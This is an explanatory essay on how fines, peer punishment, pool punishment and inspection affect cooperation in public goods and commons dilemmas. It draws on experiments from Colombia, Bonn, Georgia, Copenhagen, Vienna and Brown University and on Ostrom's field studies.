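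Each group would have earned the most if everyone had collected wood for one month. In equilibrium, selfish players would each choose six months and earn only 24% as much. In the first rounds, the villagers chose about 4.3 months on average, considerably less than selfish players would.

Five of the 14 groups then faced a quota of one month. In each round, every villager had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected and, if inspected, paid 100 pesos for each month above the quota. The expected penalty was therefore only 6.25 pesos for each month above the quota, much less than an extra month of collecting usually earned. Still, the penalty should have reduced the selfish equilibrium from six months to five and raised earnings there by 73%.

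The quota worked better at first. Villagers chose to spend an average of 2.6 months collecting wood in the first three rounds, but the average rose to 4.1 in the last three as they learned how weak the enforcement was. By then they were collecting about as much wood as before the quota but earning less, 366 pesos a round, down from 403. Expected fines account for about half of the drop in earnings.

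Cardenas and colleagues also compared villagers' choices with those that would have earned them the most, given what the rest of the group did. Before the quota, villagers collected wood for 3.5 months less than the most profitable amount. By the end, the difference was 1.7 months, and in four of the five groups it was close to zero. They conclude that the quota made people more selfish. In the fifth group, the difference grew, and the group earned 641 pesos a round, more than twice as much as the other four.

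The other nine groups had no quota but could talk for three minutes between rounds. They reduced their collecting from 4.4 months to 3.5, and the improvement lasted. This comparison is useful to a village choosing between a weak outside rule and its own discussions. It is less useful for measuring how the quota changed motives, because no group continued with neither a quota nor talks. Some of the decline in restraint under the quota might have happened anyway, although choices had been stable before it. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because only five groups had the quota and one of them was so different from the rest.

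### Reassuring people who want to contribute

A penalty can also protect people's willingness to contribute. Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, argues that cooperation is fragile without incentives even though most people aren't selfish. If a penalty makes others contribute, conditional cooperators no longer have to fear being exploited and may contribute without needing a penalty themselves.

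Suppose 40% of a large population decide what to give without regard to what others do, and the other 60% are conditional cooperators who give 80% of the average contribution. If a fine leads the first group to give 10 points more each, the average initially rises by 4 points. The conditional cooperators then give more in response, which raises the average further, until the total increase is about 7.7 points.

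The reverse happens if people in the first group decide that paying the fine is as good as contributing. If each of them gives 10 points less, the average eventually falls by 7.7. Conditional cooperators therefore magnify whatever effect a fine has on everyone else, which may be one reason mild fines produce such different results. A vote in favour of the fine can help by raising expectations before anyone has seen what others do.

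This also limits what a legal penalty can achieve by itself. Gächter points out that legal enforcement can't work in failed states because too many people disregard the law. An authority with few inspectors depends on most people complying without an inspection.

### Combining fines with disapproval

Outside the laboratory, free riders also face criticism from their neighbours. A mild fine might reduce the total pressure to contribute if people stop criticising free riders because they think enforcement is the law's job. Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, tested this with 96 students in Bonn.

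The students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a personal return of 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed. After seeing what the others gave, a player could pay one token to take three from another member. This peer punishment represented social disapproval. One version of the game also had a law, under which each player had a 1-in-8 chance of being inspected and, if inspected, paid 1.2 tokens for every token they had withheld. The expected fine was 0.15 per token, far below the 0.6 needed to deter a selfish player.

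The researchers asked players how they would punish various combinations of contributions, to compare reactions to the same behaviour with and without the law. Players who started without the law assigned each person an average of 0.84 punishment points, and 0.70 once the law was in force, so the law had replaced some of the disapproval.

Contributions still rose. In the first game each student played, the average was 11.8 tokens without the law and 15.1 with it. Because people gave more, the others had less to punish, and the actual number of punishment points fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

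Average earnings after all punishments and fines rose from 18.6 tokens to 24.7. These figures don't include the cost of running the legal system. With peer punishment alone, the students ended up with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

Kube and Traxler suggest that the law worked because it added to a penalty that was already almost large enough to deter withholding. They estimate that withholding a token cost a player 0.4 in lost return and about 0.54 in punishment from the others, a total of 0.94, which was slightly less than the token was worth. The law's fine was much too small by itself, but it raised the total to 1.09, which made contributing the better choice.

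In the Colombian experiment, villagers made their choices in private and could neither discuss them nor punish anyone while the quota was in force, so there was no pressure from neighbours for the mild penalty to reinforce. The penalty worked at first and later failed, but the results might have been different in a real village, where neighbours can see who comes home with firewood.

### What happens when the penalty ends

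Governments sometimes abolish a fine or stop enforcing it. Mekvabishvili (2023), in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, studied this in an online game with 183 people in Georgia, mostly university students. They played in fixed groups of four with 20 points each, and each point a player gave to the group returned 0.375 points to that player. Some groups played ten rounds with a fine of two points for every point withheld, then ten rounds without it. Under strong enforcement, a player who gave less than 20 points had an 81% chance of being fined. Under weak enforcement, the chance was 9%, which made the expected fine too small to deter a selfish player.

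| | Average contribution in rounds 1–10 | Average contribution in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong enforcement, then none** | 92% | 43% |
| **Weak enforcement, then none** | 82% | 46% |
| **No enforcement** | 70% | Not played |

Weak enforcement worked surprisingly well while it was in place, with contributions averaging 82%, although they began to fall after the fourth round. Oddly, nobody paid a fine. Players must have fallen short at least 117 times to produce that average, and a 9% chance of a fine each time should have led to about ten fines. The results may therefore show the effect of frequent inspections and a threat that was never carried out, rather than the effect of occasional fines.

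When the fine ended, contributions dropped at once and kept falling, to about 37% of the endowment in the last round. Mekvabishvili concludes that strong and weak enforcement crowd out people's own motives about equally. As in the repeated games Galbiati and colleagues studied, people also don't find out who would cooperate without a penalty, so they have little reason to trust each other when it ends.

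The comparison with groups that never had a fine probably exaggerates the damage, because those groups played only ten rounds and gave unusually much. Their contributions would normally have fallen if they had kept playing. Mekvabishvili also cites an experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues in which enforcement had the opposite effect in a different setting. People who had played under reliable central punishment were later more generous when they could share money with someone else.

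Some of Kube and Traxler's students also played first with the law and then without it. Their contributions fell from 15.1 tokens to 13.1, still slightly more than the 11.8 that students who started without the law gave. Peer punishment fell further instead of recovering, from 0.69 points to 0.53, as if people had become used to leaving enforcement to someone else. Their earnings stayed about the same, because the savings on punishment made up for the lower contributions.

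### Choosing a penalty that people won't treat as a price

An authority that can impose a penalty large enough to deter people has less need to worry about their motives. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention, without data to confirm it, that American day-care centres that announce large fees in proportion to the delay seem to have few late parents. In Haifa, the fine was the same for 15 minutes as for an hour, so a parent who already owed it had no further financial reason to hurry.

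If the penalty has to be mild, the St. Gallen results support letting the people subject to it adopt it themselves, preferably by a large majority. An authority that imposes a mild penalty from outside could at least consult them first. It should also avoid implying that the fine is the worst that can happen.

When one French city introduced fines for late pick-ups at its municipal day-care centres, it included parents in the working group that designed the scheme and explained the burden that lateness placed on staff. Fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. After a year, lateness had fallen. Because the city did all this at once, it is impossible to tell which part mattered most, but both explanations for the result in Haifa predict that the scheme would do better than a flat fine.

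The experiments also suggest that it matters who receives the money. If it goes to the victim, people may treat it as compensation. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, found that fines deterred more when the enforcers kept the money than when it went to society as a whole, even though offenders faced the same expected fine. Perhaps people mind a fine less if they think it will do some good. However, letting enforcers keep fines creates other problems.

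Saying clearly that free riding is wrong usually makes sense, but it can backfire. In a French experiment with a mild charge for withholding contributions, the charge raised contributions only temporarily when players were also told what they ought to do, but had a lasting effect when it was presented neutrally. This is probably because conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, become discouraged when they hear that everyone should contribute and then see that many don't. A moral message is therefore safer where most people already comply.

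Presenting a penalty as a price isn't always harmful. *Fee vs Fine* tested two penalties of the same size on people who had a chance to take money. A fee that they had to pay before taking the money reduced the total taken, while a fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. A price is also the more honest description of a charge for driving into a city centre, where the authority wants some people to pay and drive in. Calling the penalty for tax evasion a price would suggest that people are allowed to choose not to pay their taxes.

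An authority can't easily predict which of these reactions a mild fine will produce, so it may want to try one out before making it permanent. But even a temporary fine can do lasting damage. The centres in Haifa told any parents who asked that their fine had been a trial, and four weeks after the fine ended, parents were still coming late more than twice as often as before it began. A safer trial would start in a few places and leave the others without a fine for comparison, so that if the fine backfires, most people will never have experienced it.

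## Choosing between an outside authority and policing by the group

People who share a canal or a forest can also police one another. They often see who takes too much, know whose excuses are genuine, and can make life unpleasant for a free rider without inspectors or a court. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, spent decades studying such groups and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

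### Communities that manage their own resources

Hardin expected herdsmen to ruin an open pasture unless somebody coerced them. But many users of fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems have made and kept agreements without an outside enforcer, as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner pointed out in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) added that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world contradict the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

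Communities that police themselves sometimes make punishment an assigned job. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Promoting Cooperation*, describe one of Ostrom's cases, the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, where "detectives" patrolled the common land and collected fines from villagers who used it without permission. In some villages, all the eligible men took turns at the job.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed. She found that the lasting ones tended to share these features:

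- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to organise.
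- If the resource is large, small groups run their own parts of it within a larger organisation.

The small first penalties can be enough because people who cheat also risk losing their neighbours' cooperation, as in the repeated games described earlier. Conditional cooperators also learn from a small fine that somebody is watching, and the fine does little damage if the monitor has made a mistake.

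Ostrom's cases refute the claim that a common resource always needs an outside authority. They are less useful for estimating how often communities succeed without one, because some communities have kept overusing their resources. The state was also involved in some cases. In California, Ostrom studied water companies and cities that were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping into their wells. They met every month in a private association, but they also went to court against each other and asked the legislature for a special water district.

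### Paying to punish

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner also tested self-policing in the laboratory. Their players shared a resource, much like the five users in the earlier example. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others couldn't talk, but each player could pay to penalise another. In another version, groups talked once and could then penalise one another in every round.

In experiments of this kind, talk alone reduced overuse and raised earnings. *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) reports that groups that combined talk with penalties also used the resource more efficiently. These players stayed together, could build reputations and didn't know when the game would end, so even a selfish player might have punished a free rider in the hope of more cooperation later.

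Fehr and Gächter (1999) removed that motive in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They had 112 students play a linear public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a personal return of 0.4 per token contributed. In some rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and then pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and cut the other player's earnings for that round by 10%. Larger punishments cost more, up to 30 tokens for ten points. Players never learned who had punished them, and everyone knew which round was the last.

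A selfish player would never pay for this, and if everyone is selfish, the option to punish shouldn't affect contributions. In fact, it affected them a great deal:

| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **New groups every round** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Fixed groups** | 7.5 | 17.0 |

When players could punish each other, 82.5% of those in the fixed groups contributed everything they had in the last round. When the same people played without punishment, 53% gave nothing in the last round. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings to punishment. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat believable even when punishing doesn't benefit the punisher.

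The game with three people shows both the strength of this threat and its cost. A lone free rider has 40 points and the two contributors have 20 each. Suppose each contributor pays 2 points to take 6 from the free rider. The free rider drops to 28, two points less than contributing would have brought, so the threat is large enough to deter. But carrying it out cuts the group's total from 80 points to 64, barely more than the 60 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Peer punishment is therefore a good bargain only if people seldom have to use it. (Each contributor would also rather leave the punishing to the other, which is a free-rider problem of its own.)

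### When punishment does more harm than good

Later experiments had conflicting results on whether groups end up richer once they can punish, and they differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell why. To address this, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game together, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish one another.

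In the first wave of the experiment, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. In the second wave, which tested 20 new pairs several times each, welfare was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

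These players were already giving nearly three-quarters of their money without punishment, whereas Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave 38%. Punishment therefore had less room to raise contributions, and it still cost money each time someone used it.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment reduced welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme results are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for a little over a third of the variation in the measured effects.

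To find out which features mattered, the researchers built a statistical model to predict how well a group would do with punishment, given the rules of the game and how well a similar group had done without it. They then scrambled the data for one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could communicate increased the error by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Groups that can talk can agree on what everyone should give and when punishment is fair, which may prevent several people from punishing the same offence. Some of this effect may come from talking helping groups even without punishment, since the model had only a rough measure of how well each group would have done without it.

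Other features mattered mainly in combination. Playing more rounds made punishment work better only if players could talk, and it helped less if they could see one another's earnings. Perhaps people lose the will to punish when they see free riders earning more than they do. Starting the money in the shared account rather than in private accounts made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or nothing.

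The cost of punishing relative to the damage it did barely improved the model's predictions, although earlier experiments had found that punishment works better when it costs the punisher little and takes a lot from the target. This may be a weakness of the model. Still, the model predicted the results much better than people did. Alsobay and colleagues asked 500 members of the public and 53 academics to predict the same results, and none of them beat it. On average, the academics did no better than the public. A group considering peer punishment should therefore probably try it out before trusting anyone's intuition, including an expert's, about whether it will help.

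### Revenge and the punishment of high contributors

People also punish others besides free riders. During the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers who jumped the queue at petrol stations got into fistfights, and someone shot one of them dead. In 1689, John Locke argued that people should hand over their power to punish to a government because of this kind of excess. When people judge their own cases, he wrote, "passion and revenge is very apt to carry them too far".

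Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, found signs of revenge among students in Copenhagen. Low contributors who were punished in one round were more likely to punish someone in the next. They couldn't tell who had punished them, so they seem to have guessed that it was one of the high contributors. Punishing high contributors costs both sides money, and the victims tend to give less afterwards. Other experiments let people retaliate against a particular punisher, which can leave a group less cooperative than if nobody could.

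Besides revenge, some people may punish generous contributors because they want to come out ahead of the others, or because they dislike anyone whose generosity makes them look bad. How common this punishment is varies between societies, so group policing that works well in Copenhagen might fail elsewhere.

A vote on a formal penalty (one that an authority applies under a rule announced in advance) can limit the harm from such motives because it requires a majority, whereas peer punishment does not. Kamei and colleagues let groups of five students at Brown University vote on whether to fine people for keeping their points or for contributing them. About 13% of individual votes were for fining contributions, but only 2.3% of the groups' decisions were. This is close to what chance would produce, since if each of five people independently had a 13% chance of voting for such a fine, a majority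 would do so about 2% of the time.

### Voting between a formal penalty and peer punishment

Markussen and colleagues also let their students choose how to enforce contributions. Groups of five played 28 rounds. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member of the group. Each player therefore earned 40 points a round if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if no one contributed. Before every four-round block except the first, the group chose by majority vote between two of three arrangements: no penalties, peer punishment or a formal penalty.

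Under the formal penalty, each member paid a fee of either 2 or 8 points a round, which is 10% or 40% of the possible gain of 20, even if nobody broke the rule. The fine for each point withheld was 0.8 points in some sessions, enough to deter a selfish player, and 0.4 in others, which was too low to do so.

At first, about 80% of groups preferred no penalties to peer punishment. By the second time they faced this choice, at least half of the groups in every version of the experiment wanted peer punishment. In the final vote, between peer punishment and a deterrent formal penalty, 57% of groups chose the formal penalty when it cost 2 points. When it cost 8 points, about two-thirds chose peer punishment.

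Selfish players would have voted for the deterrent penalty at either price, since giving up 8 points to gain 20 would leave them 12 points ahead. But the actual gain was much smaller than 20, because players in groups with no penalties still contributed about 11 points each. The table shows roughly what players earned per round under each arrangement. The first three rows are calculated from average contributions, and the last two are earnings the researchers measured.

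| | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalties** | 11 | 31 |
| **Deterrent formal penalty costing 2** | 19 | 36 |
| **Deterrent formal penalty costing 8** | 19 | 30 |
| **Peer punishment, chosen by vote** | 18.8 | 35.6 |
| **Peer punishment, imposed by the experimenters** | 14.8 | 22.7 |

When the formal penalty cost 8, the expense cancelled out all the gains from using it. When it cost 2, groups using it did about as well as groups that had chosen peer punishment, which is consistent with the fairly close vote.

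In the last two rows, groups that had voted for peer punishment lost about 3 points per player per round to it, while groups that had it imposed on them lost about 12 and would have done better with no penalties. Only ten groups took part in this comparison, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But it suggests that leaving enforcement to the community is a poor choice if the community hasn't agreed to police itself.

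Kamei and colleagues also found that cost affected the choice when groups could design the formal penalty themselves. The formal penalty won 86% of the votes against peer punishment when it had no fixed cost, but 28% when it had a fixed cost of 5 points, a quarter of the possible gain.

Conditions in both experiments favoured peer punishment, because players saw exactly what everyone had contributed and couldn't tell who had punished them. In a village, people usually know who reported them, and fear of retaliation may stop neighbours from reporting free riders.

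### Who should punish when information is poor

Outside the laboratory, people often have only a rough idea of what others have contributed. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) tested whether one central punisher handles this uncertainty better than a group of peers. Each group had four contributors and a fifth person who shared in the public good but couldn't contribute to it. In some groups the contributors could punish one another, while in others only the fifth person could punish. Reports of each person's contribution were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

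Less accurate reports eventually lowered contributions under both systems. The two systems did about equally well when all the reports were right and when only half were. When 75% were right, peers punished much more than the central punisher did in the first 15 rounds. This may have helped keep later contributions higher, but groups with peer punishment didn't earn significantly more. Each version had only eight groups, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

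Only the peers tended to punish people for contributing more than average. The fifth person had less reason to resent generous contributors, having never been punished by the others or made to look selfish by comparison.

Central punishers did much worse in Nosenzo and Sefton's experiment, although everyone had accurate information. In groups of three, players contributed 43% of their tokens without punishment, 89% when all of them could punish and 55% when only one could. The central punisher was chosen at random, kept the role for all ten rounds and also had to decide how much to contribute. Some central punishers used their power well, but others punished badly or not at all, and nobody else in the group could make up for it. They also punished high contributors more often than peers did.

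Two other experiments that Nosenzo and Sefton review suggest that rotating the job of enforcer helps. When the same person kept the job throughout, contributions averaged 33%, compared with 56% under peer punishment. When a new person took over every round, contributions were about the same as under peer punishment and earnings were higher. The experiments differed in other ways too, but some of the Japanese villages also chose rotation. Groups can also elect the enforcer. Pirate crews elected quartermasters to share out the loot and discipline the men, and in one experiment people cooperated more under a central punisher they had elected than under one picked at random.

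A group can also replace punishment at members' discretion with an automatic fine. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) compared the two in an online experiment with 932 people in groups of four. Each player had 10 tokens, and the rule was to contribute at least 8. Monitoring revealed each player's contribution two-thirds of the time. A player caught breaking the rule lost 6 tokens under the automatic fine, or 2 tokens for each other member who chose to punish under peer punishment.

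Players contributed about 7.9 tokens with the automatic fine, 7.1 with peer punishment and 6.6 with neither. The expected fine was at most 4 tokens, but a player could save 4.8 by giving nothing instead of 8, so selfish players would have ignored the fine. Monitoring without the power to punish made no clear difference.

This is good evidence for an automatic fine when some free riders go unnoticed. It doesn't apply so well when people have false information, because the researchers made it impossible to punish anyone who had followed the rule. The hired gun experiments had the same limitation. If a system could fine contributors by mistake, those contributors would need someone to appeal to. These automatic systems all have a rule that everyone knows in advance. Fischer and colleagues conclude that merely giving one person all the power to punish isn't what makes formal enforcement work.

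### Large groups and small ones

The fixed cost of an authority matters less in a large group. If an inspector costs 40 points a round, each member of a group of five pays 8 points, the price at which most of Markussen's groups preferred to police themselves, while each member of a group of 100 pays only 0.4. A larger group may need more inspectors, but it doesn't need new rules or another courthouse for each new member.

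Peer policing gets harder as the group grows. Five people who all watch one another have 20 relationships to track, counting each direction separately, while 100 people have 9,900. In practice, nobody watches everyone, and a free rider can avoid the few people who would object.

However, a group doesn't need an inspector just because it has grown from five households to 20. Alsobay and colleagues found that, within that range, group size wasn't among the features that best predicted how well punishment worked. Their results don't show what happens in a city, and it's easier to keep track of 19 people on a screen than across a valley.

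The chance to talk may matter more. Farmers who share a canal can meet to agree on a rota and hear excuses before they punish anyone. Drivers who enter Manhattan on a given morning can't meet, so even if they all disapproved of congestion, they would have no way to agree on who should stay at home.

The best enforcer also depends on who can detect free riding. Farmers who share a canal might do well to police it themselves while leaving income tax to the state, because they can see one another's sluice gates but not one another's bank accounts.

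## Paying the enforcers and making sure they enforce

Whether farmers police their own canal or a government does it, somebody has to pay for the policing, and everyone who benefits would rather someone else paid. Suppose the three players in the earlier example can hire a guard who makes each of them contribute all 20 points. Each then gets 30 points instead of 20, before paying the guard. If the guard costs 12 points and they split the bill equally, each ends with 26. But a player who pays nothing while the other two pay 6 each ends with 30, and a player who pays all 12 alone ends with 18, less than the 20 they would have without a guard.

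Enforcement is also a public good, and the temptation to leave its cost to others is called the *second-order free-rider problem*. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) is an early statement of this problem. Olson had argued that large groups need selective incentives but hadn't asked why anyone would supply them. Some of his critics concluded that if nobody would pay for the good, nobody would pay for the incentives either.

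Oliver replied that contributing and paying for enforcement have different costs and benefits. If the guard costs only 6 points, a player who pays the full cost alone ends with 24, which is more than 20. So a selfish player who would never contribute voluntarily might still pay someone to make everybody contribute. The players then only have to settle who pays, like the two drivers in the snowdrift.

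When enforcement is a greater burden than any one person would accept, a group can offer incentives to the people who enforce. Oliver's example is a charity drive in American workplaces. The organisers give business leaders lunches and print their names in the newspaper, and in return the leaders press their employees to donate, but somebody still has to pay for the lunches. Similarly, a group that punishes members for failing to punish free riders needs someone to do that punishing, and the same problem repeats at every level. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing Free-riders*, mention a proposed solution in which each further level of punishment may be less of a burden than the one before, until the burden is so small that people punish anyway.

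Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, tested whether people would pay for enforcement in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). Members of four-person groups decided how much to give to one another and how much to put into a punishment fund, which was used to fine whoever gave the least. A selfish player would have put nothing into the fund, but many people paid, and giving rose. People who distrusted others gave less than average when there was no fund, but paid more into the fund when there was one. This makes sense if they held back mainly because they feared being exploited, since a fine that anyone could face removes that fear.

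Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups in North America and got the same main results. The Americans trusted one another more than the Japanese had and gave more when there was no fund. The two countries didn't differ in how much people paid into the fund, although he had also expected a difference there.

### A fund that fines people who don't pay into it

Yamagishi's fund is a form of *pool punishment*, in which members pay for enforcement before they know whether anyone will free ride. This costs money even if everyone contributes, just as a county has to pay its sheriff in a year without crime. Peer punishment costs nothing when everyone contributes, but then nobody can tell which members would have punished a free rider. Payments into a fund are visible even then, so the fund can fine members who don't pay.

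*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested how much this matters. In the game, each player can give one unit of money, which the experimenters triple and divide among the other players. Players can also pay half a unit into a fund, and each payment adds one unit to every offender's fine. Suppose nine of ten players pay for both the good and the fund. The table shows the tenth player's gain or loss.

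| What the tenth player pays for | The fund fines only people who don't give | The fund also fines people who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| **The good and the fund** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **The good only** | 2 | −7 |
| **Neither** | −6 | −6 |

If the fund fines only people who don't give, the tenth player does best by giving and letting the others pay for the fund. But all ten can reason this way, and once nobody pays into the fund, there are no fines. A player who stops giving then gets 3 instead of 2, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay for anything. If the fund also fines people who don't pay into it, paying for both is the best choice whenever at least two others do the same. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to free ride, so this is an assurance game.

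Zhang and colleagues divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. In each round, students had 15 seconds to choose between a game with a punishment fund, one with peer punishment, one with no punishment and not playing at all. They saw what each option had paid in the previous round. In nine groups, the fund fined only students who didn't contribute to the public good, while in the other nine it also fined those who didn't pay into the fund.

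The fund became the settled choice in six of the nine groups where it fined non-payers and in none of the nine where it didn't. About a third of students chose the fund in the first round under either rule. By the last round, 63% chose it where it fined non-payers and 19% where it didn't. Students contributed in 88% of all decisions in the groups with fines for non-payers and 49% in the groups without them. In the groups without these fines, students who chose the fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions.

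In the groups where the fund took hold most often, players earned almost the same on average in both games, 4.46 units a round with the fund and 4.49 with peer punishment. Even a fund that works perfectly uses up half a unit of the two that each player gains when everyone gives. The fund's advantage was stability, since nobody could profit by leaving the punishing to others. In the peer game, students who punished earned 3.78 units a round, about one unit less than those who gave and let others punish.

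A real fund may also run out of money. In Zhang's game, a single payment was enough to fine any number of offenders in the group. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, gave groups of four a fund that could take no more from offenders than it held, and asked whom it should punish first. Although the fund exists to make people contribute to the good, if it starts by punishing those who don't, it may have nothing left to punish people who don't pay into the fund, so people stop paying.

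Suppose four people have one token each, and the fund takes one token from non-payers for every token it holds. If three people pay, the fourth saves one token by not paying but loses three. In the experiment, groups paid far more into the fund and contributed the most to the public good when they punished non-payers before non-contributors. With triple the punishing power, the fund could punish both, so the order no longer mattered.

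However, groups that punished non-payers first didn't earn more than the others, because they kept paying into the fund after everyone was already contributing. Ozono and colleagues point out that a ruler who could keep the surplus might therefore like this rule.

A state that pays its inspectors out of taxes runs a fund of this kind. Someone who evades tax fails to pay for both roads and inspectors, and the inspectors can pursue that person for the whole amount. Collecting the money for both through one tax makes it hard to free ride on enforcement alone, but it doesn't explain how the first inspectors got paid. In models of very large populations, such funds rarely emerge by themselves. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) finds that a temporary reward fund can help, provided that it also rewards people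 who pay for punishment. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kiyonari and Barclay, 2008) suggests that rewards may work better than punishment at this second level.

### A little work from many citizens

A tax can fund inspectors, but it can't ensure that the government uses them well. Citizens in a democracy are supposed to monitor their officials and vote out the bad ones. This takes time, and one person's effort almost never changes the result, so a selfish citizen would leave it to others.

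Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019), in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, built this into an experiment with 480 students at Brown University. In each round, students in groups of 24 decided how much to give to a public sector that made everyone's private business more profitable. Each student earned 258 points if everyone gave the best amount and 100 if nobody gave anything. But when the others gave the best amount, a student earned 121 points more by giving nothing than by giving that amount too. A heavy fine could remove this temptation, but the group had it only in some rounds.

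The chance that the fine applied depended on puzzles that the students solved at the start of the round. They had 40 seconds to solve consumer puzzles for money or political puzzles for no pay. If they solved ten or fewer political puzzles, there was no fine. Each further political puzzle raised the chance of a fine by one in thirty, until it became certain at forty.

A fine was worth up to 158 points to each student, so solving one more political puzzle earned a student at most 158/30, or about 5.3 points. Solving a consumer puzzle earned 10 points in some sessions and 22 in others, so a selfish student would never solve a political one. But each political puzzle was worth about 126 points to the whole group.

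In half the sessions, the researchers also put students in circles of six, where they could see how many political puzzles each member had solved and rate one another.

| | Political puzzles solved per round | Rounds with a fine | Public funding, as a share of the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzle costs 10, with circles** | 28.8 | 61% | 65% |
| **Puzzle costs 10, no circles** | 25.9 | 43% | 49% |
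| **Puzzle costs 22, with circles** | 20.4 | 40% | 46% |
| **Puzzle costs 22, no circles** | 17.0 | 24% | 34% |

When there was no fine, giving fell to about 13% of the best amount, as it usually does in such games. But the students kept solving political puzzles for all 15 rounds, with no sign of decline. Kamei and colleagues call this a "leverage effect". Few people would voluntarily give the government a third of their income, but many will spend an hour voting, and if enough people do, their votes can sustain a government that collects that much in tax.

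This is a good explanation of why anyone bothers, because it requires only a modest willingness to do one's share. But the students got a fine imposed in fewer than half of all rounds, even though each of them could noticeably change the odds. A voter among millions can't, so self-interest gives them even less reason to take part. The experiment also assumes that the fine works by itself once enough citizens take an interest. A computer fined everyone who gave too little, whereas human enforcers might slack off or make deals.

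### When inspectors respond to the fine

Human inspectors have their own incentives. If most people obey a rule, checking them wastes effort, but if inspectors stop checking, people have less reason to obey. Game theorists study this problem in the *inspection game*. Suppose a person gains 10 points by breaking a rule and pays a fine of F if an inspector catches them. The inspector loses 2 points for each check and gains 8 for each offender caught.

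| | The inspector checks | The inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Person obeys** | Person 0, inspector −2 | Person 0, inspector 0 |
| **Person breaks the rule** | Person 10 − F, inspector 6 | Person 10, inspector 0 |

If F is below 10, people break the rule even if they are certain to pay it. If F is above 10, no fixed pair of choices by people and inspectors lasts. When everyone obeys, inspectors stop checking to save the 2 points. People then start breaking the rule, inspectors start checking again, and people go back to obeying.

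The only equilibrium is a mixture in which neither side can gain by changing. Let *p* be the chance of a check and *v* the share of people who break the rule. Breaking the rule gains 10 and costs *p* × F on average, so people are indifferent when

p = 10/F.

A check costs 2 and brings in 8 × *v* on average, so inspectors are indifferent when

v = 2/8 = 25%.

The fine doesn't appear in the second formula. With fines of 20, 40 and 100, inspectors check 50%, 25% and 10% of people respectively, but a quarter of people break the rule in each case. (This could mean that everyone breaks it a quarter of the time or that a quarter of people always break it.) A heavier fine deters people at first, but inspectors then find fewer offenders and check less often, until breaking the rule is as attractive as before.

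The political scientist George Tsebelis argued around 1990 that heavier penalties reduce the amount of policing but not crime. Becker's theory had treated the chance of detection as something an authority sets. Tsebelis thought this was a mistake, because the police respond to criminals just as criminals respond to the police.

On this account, an authority that wants fewer offences should change what inspectors gain and lose. If inspectors lose 1 point for each check instead of 2, the share of people who break the rule falls to 12.5%. If they gain 20 points for catching an offender instead of 8, the share falls to 10%. The Danish tax results fit the first change, since people evaded very little tax on income that a computer could check at almost no cost.

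Tsebelis's critics pointed out that the result depends on inspectors deciding case by case whether to check. Suppose the fine is 40 and the authority can commit in advance to checking 26% of people. Anyone who breaks the rule then loses 0.4 points on average, so every self-interested person obeys. The checks cost 0.52 points per person and catch nobody. With a fine of 100, checking 11% is enough and costs only 0.22 points per person. Becker's advice to combine large fines with rare checks therefore works again.

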